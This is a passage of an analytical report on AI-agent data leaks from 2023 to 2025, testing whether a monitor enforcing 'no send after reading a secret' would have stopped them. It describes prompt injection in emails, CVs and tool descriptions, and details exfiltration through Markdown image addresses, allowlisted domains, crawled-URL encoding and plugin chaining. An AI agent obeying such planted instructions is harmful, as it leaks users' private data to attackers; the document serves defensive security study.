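# Data leaks from AI agents, 2023 to 2025, tested against the rule "no send after reading a secret"

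## How does an AI agent come to leak private data?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output, for example by searching a mailbox, opening a file or posting a message. An agent usually has its user's access rights, so anyone who can steer the model can reach what the user can reach. Between 2023 and 2025, security researchers published many ways to steer agents, and a good number of these gave the researcher private data. In these leaks, the agent tends to read something private and then send something out. This order suggests a simple safeguard, "no send after reading a secret", which a program outside the model could enforce without judging whether any text is malicious.

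### Model, context and tools

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In a workplace assistant, the context typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any emails or documents the software has fetched. The model has no other information about the user's affairs and cannot change anything in them on its own. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model suggests a list of steps and the person carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email.

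An AI agent acts through tools, which the developer lists in the model's context. When the model outputs a correctly formatted tool call, the surrounding software runs it. A tool call consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as a file-reading tool and a file's path. The software adds the result to the context as text, and the model produces its next output. This repeats until the model writes an answer for the user. The user interface, such as a chat window or code editor, takes in the user's request and displays the answer. Displaying the answer can itself cause network traffic, because a browser has to fetch an image from a web server before showing it.

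Real products add more parts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists memory and planning workflows among an agent's components. Each component gives attackers another way in. A web search, for instance, brings text written by strangers into the agent's context.

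### Why text can act as an instruction

The model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one run of tokens. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the system will read the CV anyway.

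Prompt injection is text planted in content the model reads, which the model then follows as if the user had written it. Anything in the context that an outsider could have written counts as untrusted content, such as a CV, an incoming email or a bug report on a public software project. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the problem's first appearance to September 2022 and says that the attacker was at first the person typing into the chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described attacks in which the user was the victim. It found that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page in the browser's sidebar. It also anticipated attacks in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions and follows them by looking up personal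 data and sending emails.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command so that the database never runs the input. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and don't distinguish data from instructions. Developers can mark outside text as data or train models to give it less weight. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in that text. David C therefore puts more trust in fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. The rule "no send after reading a secret" is a safeguard of this kind.

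### A leak in five events

In an invented example, an office worker named Dana asks an assistant with email and file tools to summarize the morning's email. One message, from an outsider, contains hidden instructions to find the company's salary file and email its contents to an outside address.

| | Event | What happens | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User request | Dana asks for a summary of the morning's email | Dana, through the chat window |
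| 2 | Read of an outsider's email | Tool call: read today's inbox. Result: the messages, including the planted instructions | The tool server for email |
| 3 | Read of a private file | Tool call: open the salary file. Result: its contents | The tool server for files |
| 4 | Outbound message | Tool call: send an email with the salary figures to an outside address. Result: sent | The tool server for email |
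| 5 | Receipt | The message arrives in the attacker's mailbox | The attacker's mail provider |

The first four rows are a simplified trace, the ordered record of events in one run of an agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as the sequence of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. Researchers divide this sequence in more or less detail. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lists seven entries for a very similar leak, because it includes the developer's opening instructions and separates each file read from its result. That sequence ends with the attempt to send the data. The agent's trace doesn't record whether the data arrives, which happens on somebody else's machine.

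The right-hand column doesn't list the model provider, whose computers run the model between events and turn the context into the next tool call. The request to open the salary file therefore comes from the provider's machines, and the tool server opens the file. Dana may not notice any of this, because the summary arrives as usual and events 3 and 4 are visible only if the interface displays each tool call. Even then, neither event would look strange on its own, since office assistants open files and send email all day.

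The user's browser, the user, or the product itself can carry out some of these events instead of the model. If the model had written the salary figures into the web address of an image in its answer, Dana's browser would have carried out event 4 by requesting the image, with no email tool involved. With a link instead of an image, Dana would have carried out event 4 by clicking it. Some products also fetch relevant emails and place them in the context before the model runs, so the model reads them without making a tool call.

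Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. Dana's case qualifies because asking for a summary is ordinary use. It would not qualify if the assistant had shown Dana the outgoing message and waited for approval, or if the figures could leave only through a click on a link. Some attacks need even less from the victim. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. According to Brodt and colleagues, merely sharing a document or a calendar invitation set off the leak in GeminiJack, a December 2025 attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. EchoLeak, a June 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is also called zero-click.

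### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Willison (2025) explains in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that people usually install and run tool servers on their own computers. The servers can also run remotely. Agents and tool servers usually communicate over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Products that have adopted MCP include ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code, according to Anthropic in TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

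Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out the steps of the exchange. The agent's application requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The model picks a tool, the application sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns a result for the model to process. Because the descriptions are also text in the model's context, an attacker who writes a server can plant instructions in them. Willison gives the example of a tool for adding two numbers whose description includes an instruction to read a private file first.

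Under the specification, there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so developers can leave out the confirmation prompt. Willison quoted this sentence in April 2025 and urged developers to treat the "SHOULD" as a "MUST".

In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the agent's application is the "host", and the full conversation stays with it. Servers should receive only the information they need and should not see into one another. This helps privacy, but it means the email server in Dana's case gets an address and some body text, with no sign that the text came from a file another server had just opened. The host handles the traffic with both servers, so it is the natural place to check whether a read came before a send.

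### Demonstrations and thefts

Most of what is publicly known about these leaks comes from demonstrations. A researcher sets up an account, stores a harmless secret in it, plants instructions where an outsider could have put them, and checks whether the secret reaches a server the researcher controls. The researcher then usually tells the vendor, waits for a fix and publishes. Evidence of a real theft has to come from logs, victims or investigators.

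Brodt and colleagues tabulate 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026: three from 2023, twelve from 2024 and 21 since. Twenty include data theft as an outcome. Real thefts are few and hard to confirm. The first real financial loss they describe is the Freysa case of November 2024, in which a player persuaded an AI agent to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game that invited players to try this, and the loss was money rather than private data. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes several more cases as "identified and/or exploited in the real world", which leaves unclear how many had victims.

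Google researchers looked for real attacks by searching Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for typical injection phrases. They had a model sort the hits and then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a particular business, and a small number of attempts at data theft, mostly crude. Attackers did not seem to be making wide use of the methods that researchers had published in 2025, but malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The search is decent evidence about public web pages but very weak evidence about inboxes and shared documents, which the archive does not contain. An attack on a workplace assistant would more likely arrive through those.

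There are other reasons not to infer too much from the small number of known thefts. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that published attacks may be a biased sample, because capable attackers who succeed may never disclose it. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents by August 2026. Researchers also continue to demonstrate attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Some attacks are made public before they are fixed. A researcher at the security firm Adversa got Elon Musk's Grok assistant to leak user data, and the leak still worked in August, although the vendor had known about it since June, according to SC Media's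 *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

A researcher's demonstration is nearly as useful as a real theft for testing a rule about the order of events, because the product goes through the same steps whoever owns the secret. Its one shortcoming is that the researcher had to beat only the defences the product had at the time, while an attacker who faced the rule would look for a way around it.

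A published report normally explains where the planted text sat, what data leaked and by what route, often with screenshots and the dates of the vendor's response. In a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, for example, an agent connected to WhatsApp sent a user's message history to a stranger's number. Willison's account of it reprints the planted instructions and a screenshot of the outgoing call. Reports often lack the full trace, because researchers usually test commercial products from the outside, and the developer's standing instructions, the documents the software fetched and any hidden tool calls stay with the vendor. Sometimes nobody has a trace to publish. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from three collections that researchers had assembled for testing,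 and found that even these runs rarely record whether a person approved an action and never record the time.

The sequence of events in a published leak is partly a reconstruction. If a password appears in the attacker's server log, something read it and something sent it. But it often has to be inferred from the vendor's documentation and the researcher's screenshots whether the model requested the password with a tool call or the product had already loaded it into the context.

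## What exactly does the rule forbid?

An earlier version of the rule appears in *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which uses "no send after a file read" as its first worked example of a policy that a monitor can enforce. A monitor is a program that sees each step another program is about to take and can refuse it. Schneider's concern was code from elsewhere running on the user's machine, such as a Java program, which might read files and then send messages about them. An agent that follows planted text could do the same, and the rule applies to it almost unchanged. The hard part with agents is deciding which events count as reads and which as sends.

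### Two states and three arrows

Schneider draws the rule as an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. The monitor is in one state at a time and follows an arrow each time the program takes a step. It starts in the state "no file read", and the only other state is "file read". The diagram has three arrows:

- from "no file read" back to itself, for any step that is not a file read
- from "no file read" to "file read", for a file read
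- from "file read" back to itself, for any step that is not a send

The "file read" state has no arrow for a send. The monitor stops the program before it takes any step for which the current state has no arrow. Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Security Automata & Instrumentation* explains a missing arrow as leading to a hidden error state, which the automaton would enter when no drawn arrow fits. No arrow leads back to "no file read", so after one file read the program cannot send for the rest of the run.

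Dana's leak shows how the automaton works. Suppose the salary file is the only secret and any email to an outside address counts as a send.

| Event | State before | What the monitor does | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana asks for a summary | no file read | Allows it | no file read |
| 2. The agent reads the inbox | no file read | Allows it, because the inbox has no secret label | no file read |
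| 3. The agent opens the salary file | no file read | Allows it and changes state | file read |
| 4. The agent emails the figures to an outsider | file read | Refuses it | file read |
| 5. The attacker receives the message | | Has nothing to do, because no message left | |

The monitor intervenes late, since by event 4 the planted instructions have already influenced the model and the salary figures are in its context. The monitor detects neither fact and doesn't need to, because it only has to record that a secret read has happened. Dana can still get a summary, because a plain-text answer to Dana doesn't count as a send.

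In Schneider's basic design, the monitor ends the whole program at the forbidden step. Schneider concedes that this may look draconian and considers telling the program about the refusal instead, so that it can try something else. Monitors for agents tend to do this. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor that returns a short explanation to the model, which can then continue. In Dana's case, the model could try a different outside address or wording, but the monitor would refuse these too, because its state would still be "file read".

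Fredrikson lists three conditions for enforcing any such automaton. The automaton must fit in finite memory, which is easy with two states. The monitor must be able to stop the program before the forbidden step, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The last condition is easy to overlook with coding agents, which might be able to change the monitor's state if they can run commands on the machine where it is stored.

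### Two formulas and the event that divides them

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events, and most tools that enforce such rules use some form of it. One way to write the rule looks forward from the read:

G(read → X G ¬send)

Here "read" is true of an event that reads a secret, and "send" is true of an event that sends something out. The arrow means "if, then", ¬ means "not", G means "at this event and at every later one", and X means "at the next event". The formula means that whenever an event reads a secret, no later event may send anything out. An agent's run eventually stops, so X must count as satisfied when there is no next event. Otherwise a run that ended with a read would break the rule even if the agent had sent nothing.

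The other way looks back from the send:

G(send → ¬O read)

O means "now or at some earlier event", so the formula forbids a send if a secret has been read at that event or any earlier one. This form suits a monitor, which has to decide whether to allow a send from the events so far.

Both formulas forbid event 4 in Dana's case. They differ on a single event that both reads and sends. Suppose the email server offers a tool that takes a file name and an address and mails the file to that address. The agent's first tool call uses it on the salary file, so "read" and "send" are both true of that call.

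The automaton allows the call. It is in the state "no file read", and the call, which is a file read, moves it to "file read". It tests for sends only when it is already in "file read". The forward formula also allows the call, because its ban starts at the next event. The backward formula forbids it, because O includes the present event, which is a read. If O meant "strictly earlier", all three would allow the call.

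The backward formula is clearly better for security, since mailing out a secret file in one step is as much a leak as doing it in two. But the disagreement also depends on how finely the monitor divides the run. An operating-system monitor might record the same call as a file read followed by a network connection, in which case the automaton and both formulas would forbid the connection.

Small differences in notation change what a rule forbids. Xiao and colleagues list a rule of nearly the same form that forbids modifying a file after an anti-money-laundering check. They write it without X, as G(a → G ¬m), so the ban also covers the event that triggers it. With "read" and "send" in place of a and m, their rule would block the mail-a-file call.

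### Order instead of data flow

Dana's employer wants the salary figures to stay inside the company. The rule forbids the agent from sending anything after it reads the figures, whether or not the message includes them, because anything sent after that point might contain them.

This makes the rule too strict in some cases. If Dana opens the salary file with the assistant's help and then asks it to confirm a meeting with a supplier, the monitor blocks the confirmation, although it contains nothing secret. Schneider warns that a policy stronger than the intended one may forbid acceptable runs, with "potentially significant adverse consequences". How often the rule blocks acceptable messages depends on the work people give their agents.

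The rule's main strength is also that it ignores content. A filter that searches outgoing messages for salary figures fails if the model translates them, encodes them, or spreads them over several harmless-looking sentences. The order rule blocks the message in all these cases. Xiao and colleagues note that another of their checks, which recognises suspicious values by matching text, doesn't follow information that the model has rewritten.

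Schneider notes in a footnote that monitors of this kind, when they are said to prevent information flow, actually enforce a different policy, one that implies the absence of flow but is not equivalent to it. This is because whether information has flowed in one run depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs, and a monitor can observe only the current run.

The rule can be enforced only if the monitor recognises every read and every send. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send messages, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that whoever writes the rule must find them all. They must also find every way to read a secret. With an agent, most of the difficulty comes from identifying these reads and sends.

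### A narrow version and a wide version

The narrow version of the rule applies only to tool calls. The monitor sits between the model and its tools and recognises reads and sends by the tool's name and arguments. Developers can add this monitor to many existing products because the agent's application already handles every tool call as structured text. But it misses any document that the product puts in the context without a tool call, and any request that Dana's browser makes to load an image in the answer.

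Under the wide version, any entry of private data into the model's context counts as a read, and any outbound request that the agent's output or actions cause counts as a send, so the rule covers both gaps. This version is much harder to build and is closer to a specification than to an installable product, because the monitor needs information from the search system, the tools, the chat window and the network, which different companies may run.

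In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for tool calls and used the proof checker Lean to prove that it applies its rules correctly. They state that the guarantee holds only if every consequential tool call passes through the monitor and the monitor's information matches the real state of the system. No proof about tool calls can cover a browser that fetches an image without a tool call.

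Either version still leaves four choices to whoever sets it up.

#### What counts as a secret

A secret is data that the user or organisation doesn't want outsiders to have, and the monitor can recognise it only by a label. The label may be a mark on the document or the file's location. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses location in its example, which matches any read from a folder where users keep their SSH keys (files that let their owner log in to other machines). Keys are easy to label because they are kept in known places, whereas salary figures may also turn up in an email, a chat message or the minutes of a meeting.

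What the rule forbids depends on which data is labelled secret. If the whole inbox is secret, an email assistant can't write to anyone outside the company once it has read any mail, which makes it too limited to be useful. If only the salary file is secret, the assistant can still send out the same figures when it finds them quoted in an email.

The developer also has to decide how the monitor should treat unlabelled data. The backward formula allows a send if no secret was read earlier, so a monitor that treats unlabelled data as harmless will allow a send even after the agent has read an unlabelled secret. Sankar and colleagues avoid this kind of mistake by refusing a call whenever information the rule needs is missing or malformed. With that policy, an organisation that had labelled few of its documents would end up close to Schneider's original rule, which forbids sending after any file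 read.

#### What counts as a send

A send is an event that makes data available to someone outside the user's trust boundary, which is the set of people and services allowed to have the data. Examples include emailing a stranger, commenting on a public web page, and opening a private file to anyone with the link. Emailing salaries to a colleague who is allowed to see them is not a send.

A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether the tool sends data. Kekatos and colleagues, in their tests on recorded runs, counted a tool as an export if its name contained a listed term such as "send_email", "share", "upload" or "publish". They excluded tools whose names begin with words such as "get" or "fetch", reasoning that these tools only read. The exclusion is sensible for separating lookups from actions, but a tool that fetches a web page also sends the page's address, and an attacker can have the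 model put a secret in that address.

Tools that run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) pose a bigger problem because one tool can do nearly anything. Sankar and colleagues' monitor stopped general shell commands in one set of tests because it could not model their effects. *Tether* (2026) compares two ways of writing a rule against uploading a file that was copied from a particular server list and not rewritten since. The rule can refer to writing and copying directly when each has its own tool, but with a general shell tool each event is a string of command text, so the rule only approximates the same intent.

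A monitor inside the operating system avoids some of this guesswork. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* applies temporal rules to system events such as file reads, using eBPF to run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. There, the monitor can detect a file read however the command was worded. But a monitor on the machine that runs the agent's commands cannot observe a mailbox on another company's server or an image in a chat window on Dana's laptop.

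#### When the state resets

Schneider's automaton never leaves the "file read" state, so the program can't send anything for the rest of its run. That is reasonable for a program that runs for a few minutes, but an assistant that someone uses every day for a year must be able to send again at some point. The natural time to lift the ban is when a new session starts with an empty context, because the model no longer has the secret. This fails if the agent saved the secret in a memory or a note that the next session loads, unless the saved copy is still labeled as secret.

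Sankar and colleagues let developers limit the history a rule checks to one conversation, one user, one resource or a period of time. A time limit suits permissions better than secrets. For example, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule under which a person's consent to an export lapses after 24 hours, but salary figures in the context are as easy to leak after 25 hours as after one. Scope also matters for related rules, such as Invariant Labs' limit of one code repository per session.

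#### Whether the monitor can prevent the event

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. One of its examples is a rule that bars logins for a time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up time, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins, because only the forbidden event has to be preventable.

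A monitor can enforce the rule even if it only detects that the product has loaded a private email, as long as it can block the send. If it finds the send in a network log afterwards, it has detected a leak but not prevented it. The check also has to come before the tool runs because, as Xiao and colleagues note, withholding a tool's result from the model doesn't undo what the tool did.

### Writing the rule with current tools

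Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a monitor with its own rule language. The language has a construct called Seq, which is true of a trace if one kind of tool call comes before another. Putting "not" in front of it gives a version of the rule for Dana's company:

`¬Seq(read_file(path = p), contains(p, "salary"), send_email(to = r), ¬contains(r, "@ourfirm"))`

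In its narrow version, the rule forbids any run in which the agent reads a file with "salary" in its path and later emails an address that lacks "@ourfirm". Text matching determines both which files are secret and which recipients are trusted. This matching is fragile, since an attacker could pass the test by using an address at "@ourfirm-payroll".

Agent-C expresses the rule as a negated Seq and translates it into first-order logic, so the rule is broken if there is a matching read at some time t and a matching send at a later time t′. Before each tool call runs, a program called a solver checks whether adding the call to the trace would break the rule. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate a different call. Because t′ must be strictly later than t, the rule allows a single call that both reads and sends, as Schneider's automaton does. A developer who wants to catch such calls has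 to add a separate rule against them.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4 per cent of cases without Agent-C and in all cases with it, and the share of tasks completed within policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. This is good evidence that a monitor can enforce rules about order without seriously disrupting the agent's work. But many of those rules require an earlier step, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an order, and an agent can comply by going back and doing it. An agent can't undo having read a secret, so "no send after reading a secret" may well leave more tasks unfinished.

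Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that rules can refer to particular data, such as a recipient, and "metric" means that they can set time limits. A program called MonPoly checks a log against the rule and reports the violations. Their rule for exports looks for one without earlier approval:

export(a) AND NOT ONCE approved(a)

ONCE plays the part of O in the backward formula. "No send after reading a secret" needs the same pattern without the NOT:

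send(r) AND ONCE secret_read()

This formula reports every recipient r of a send that came after a secret was read. MonPoly's ONCE operator includes the present, so the formula also applies to a single event that the log records as both a read and a send. A developer can keep runs separate by attaching the run's number to each event, as Kekatos and colleagues did for some of their logs.

Because the rule about secrets drops the NOT, an incomplete log affects it differently from the export rule. If the log lacks an approval that someone gave, the export rule raises a false alarm, but if it lacks a secret read, the rule about secrets raises no alarm and the leak goes through. Missing entries therefore do more harm here than in rules that require approval. Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly only on finished logs, some recorded from agents and some they wrote themselves, so it could report violations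 but not refuse calls.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues, who compile their rules into automata, report a delay of 0.16 milliseconds per tool call in one test. Agent-C is slower, and the open model Qwen3-32B takes an average of 480 seconds per task with it, compared with 333 without a monitor.

### Three verdicts

A published leak gets one of three verdicts. It is "stopped by the narrow version" if the secret entered through a recognisable tool call and a later recognisable tool call sent it out. It is "stopped only by the wide version" if the read or the send happened outside the tool calls, but private data still entered the context before an outbound request. Otherwise it is "not stopped". Variations on Dana's case show the difference:

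| What happens | Narrow version | Wide version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the salary file with a tool and emails the figures out | Refuses the email | Refuses the email | Stopped by the narrow version |
| The agent opens the file with a tool and puts the figures in the address of an image in its answer | Finds a read but no send | Refuses the image request | Stopped only by the wide version |
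| The product loads the file into the context by itself, and the agent emails the figures out | Finds a send but no read | Refuses the email | Stopped only by the wide version |
| The agent's first tool call is a shell command that uploads the file without showing it to the model | Finds no earlier read | Finds no earlier entry into the context | Not stopped |

The last row follows Schneider's automaton, which matches the word "after" in the rule's name. Under the backward formula, the monitor would block the upload if it classified the command as both a read and a send, so a leak of this kind needs a note saying so.

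All three verdicts rely on assumptions that favour the rule. The leaked data is labelled secret before the run begins, the monitor's list of sends includes the tool or request that carried the data out, and the destination counts as outside the trust boundary. The state doesn't reset between the read and the send, and the monitor can refuse the send. Organisations often lack such labels, so a favourable verdict means only that the rule could have stopped the leak with the right set-up. If a verdict depends on an unlikely label, such as a secret mark on every email in an inbox, the verdict should include that label.

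If a published account doesn't make clear how the secret entered the context, the narrow version of the rule might or might not have stopped the leak, so the report has to keep both verdicts.

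## Would it have stopped leaks through images in chat answers?

Researchers began reporting leaks through images in real chat products in spring 2023. Only the wide version of the rule would have stopped these leaks, as in the variation on Dana's case with an image in the answer. It would have done so mostly by acting as a ban on images from outside servers.

### How an image address carries data

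Chat products usually let the model format its answers in Markdown, a notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word put it in italics. To show a picture, the model writes the picture's web address between a few punctuation marks. A web address can end with extra data after a question mark, which websites use for search terms and the like. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on the blog of the security researcher Johann Rehberger, explains how an attacker can use this space:

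1. The model follows planted instructions and writes an image reference. The address points to the attacker's server, and the model fills the space after the question mark with private data from its context.
2. The chat window turns the reference into an image tag, the standard way to place a picture on a web page.
3. The browser requests the image from the attacker's server, without a click from the user. The request includes the full address.
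4. The attacker's server records the address in its log.

The image request carries the data, so the leak works even if no image appears. In a demonstration from Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, the chat displayed no image, but the researchers' server still received a secret key. The model only writes the answer containing the image link, and a trace would record this as an ordinary answer to the user.

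### ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat

Three early reports describe nearly the same sequence in different products. Bing Chat was Microsoft's web assistant, and GitHub Copilot Chat is a programming assistant, here used as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code.

| Event | ChatGPT | Bing Chat | GitHub Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user shares something private in the chat, such as code to fix | The user opens a web page that contains a secret and an outsider's comment | The developer mentions something private in the chat |
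| 2 | The user pastes in text from the attacker's page, which includes planted instructions | The user starts a chat, and the product loads the page into the context | The developer asks about a source file, and the extension loads it, including planted instructions |
| 3 | The model adds an image to its answer, with the code in the address | Two turns later, the model adds an image, with a summary of the page and the chat in the address | The model starts its answer with an image, with data from the chat in the address |
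| 4 | The browser requests the image | The browser requests the image | The editor's chat panel requests the image |

Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes the ChatGPT leak. Willison (2023) brought it to wider notice on 14 April 2023 in a post of the same name. When a user copied text from the attacker's page, a script added the instructions to it, so the user pasted more than they had selected. The image was a single transparent pixel. In one test, ChatGPT had just corrected a login function, and the corrected code, including its password, reached the attacker's server.

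Samoilenko also tried instructions to add such an image to the end of every later answer, with the user's latest message in the image's address. The server then received each message as the chat went on. The leak ended with that chat, unlike in later attacks, where the instructions persisted across chats. The method was unreliable because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. Samoilenko found it easy to extract earlier prompts and code, but very difficult to extract passwords or access keys by explicitly requesting them.

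In the Bing Chat leak, the secret was further down the same page as the planted instructions, so a single event brought in both. Rehberger built in the two-turn delay to show how much control the attacker had. Microsoft received the report on 8 April 2023 and told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. Rehberger's later Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* puts the fix in May, but the dated timeline from 2023 is probably the better source.

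Rehberger found the same flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat and reported it on 25 February 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, GitHub replied on 6 March that it was already tracking the problem, and confirmed a fix on 12 June. The planted text was in a code comment. Outsiders can easily put text there because programmers use other people's code all the time.

### Why the order of events hardly matters here

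The narrow version of the rule would have allowed all three leaks, because under it there was neither a read nor a send. The secret was already in the conversation or in a page that the product had loaded, so the model didn't have to look anything up. The browser or the editor then made the request that sent the secret out.

The wide version would have refused the image request, so the verdict on each leak is "stopped only by the wide version".

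This verdict depends on a label, and people don't label what they type into a chat window. If unlabelled messages count as harmless, the monitor allows all three leaks. If the whole conversation counts as secret, the user's first message counts as a read, and "O read" stays true until the chat ends. The backward formula G(send → ¬O read) then reduces to G ¬send, which forbids every send. In practice, the rule blocks all remote images except those from servers inside the trust boundary.

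In some products, the monitor would be in that state before the user typed anything. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* found that ChatGPT's standing instructions included details from the user's past chats, so the first answer could leak them.

The order of reading and sending would matter again if a program could tell private messages from harmless ones. A chat about holiday destinations could then display images from any website until the user pasted in a payslip. But the program would have to judge the content of each message, which the rule was meant to avoid. For an ordinary chat window, banning the images seems simpler.

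### What the vendors did instead

Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat included a content security policy, which is a list a website sends with its pages of the servers from which the browser may load images and other material. Bing's list allowed images from four Microsoft domains. Rehberger could see the policy from outside, but not any other changes Microsoft may have made.

A content security policy does almost exactly what the wide version does when the whole conversation is secret. It is also easier to build, because browsers already enforce lists of allowed domains and don't need to track earlier events. The list is the weak point, since an attacker needs only one allowed server that stores data or passes it on. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an email assistant whose list included the domain for Google Docs. Google Forms uses the same domain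 and accepts answers through a web address, so the model could write an "image" address that submitted the user's emails to the attacker's form. PromptArmor extracted parts of more than 40 emails with one answer. A company can also lose control of a domain on its list. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* recounts how Salesforce's policy still named an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customer data. An order rule that checks destinations by domain would have allowed both leaks.

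Other fixes stop the image from loading. GitHub's 2024 fix seems to have done this, since Rehberger found that Copilot Chat no longer displayed Markdown images. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, describes it slightly differently, as a block on images from untrusted domains. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, Microsoft fixed that site, which is for trying out models, apparently by inserting one space into the image notation so that the site no longer recognised it as an image.

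#### OpenAI's address check

OpenAI took longer to act. *ChatGPT Plugins* records that Rehberger reported the image leak on 9 April 2023 and learned that OpenAI considered image display a feature and planned no changes. In December 2023, ChatGPT's web page began checking each image address with an OpenAI server before loading the image. If the server flagged the address as unsafe, the browser never contacted the attacker.

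OpenAI didn't publish its criteria, so Rehberger tested the check with 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that nine passed, enough to send the word "hi" as two image requests. Nine addresses could in principle encode any text, because two requests in a row give 81 combinations. Browsers make this harder, since they may reuse a stored copy of an image or send requests out of order. The check also ran only in the web page, so ChatGPT's iPhone app remained vulnerable to the original attack. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "half-baked" and would have preferred a block on all outside images.

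OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025 and explained it in January 2026 in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found that exact address in public. The crawler has no access to conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain data from one. For any other address, ChatGPT tries a different site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites, partly because many such sites forward visitors elsewhere and partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

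The crawler check prevents the model from writing a secret into a new address, but the model can still choose among addresses the crawler has already recorded. Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 recorded pages already and could assign a letter or digit to each. A choice among 36 addresses carries about 5.2 bits, or one character, and a choice among 4,096 carries 12 bits. Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should refuse to load the same address twice in a session, which would force the attacker to prepare many more addresses.

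OpenAI's check blocks fewer harmless pictures than the wide version of the rule, but it lets a patient attacker extract small amounts of data. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a product whose users want to see pictures, though it would be a poor one when the secret is as short as a password.

### When one plugin triggered another

ChatGPT's plugins, introduced in 2023, let the model call outside services, so leaks through plugins did involve tool calls. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes one that Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, reported on 19 May:

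1. The user asks ChatGPT to visit a web page. ChatGPT calls WebPilot, a browsing plugin, which returns the page with its planted instructions.
2. ChatGPT calls Zapier, a plugin with access to the user's mailbox, and receives the latest email.
3. ChatGPT summarises the email in 20 words and adds the summary to an address on the attacker's server.
4. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to open that address.

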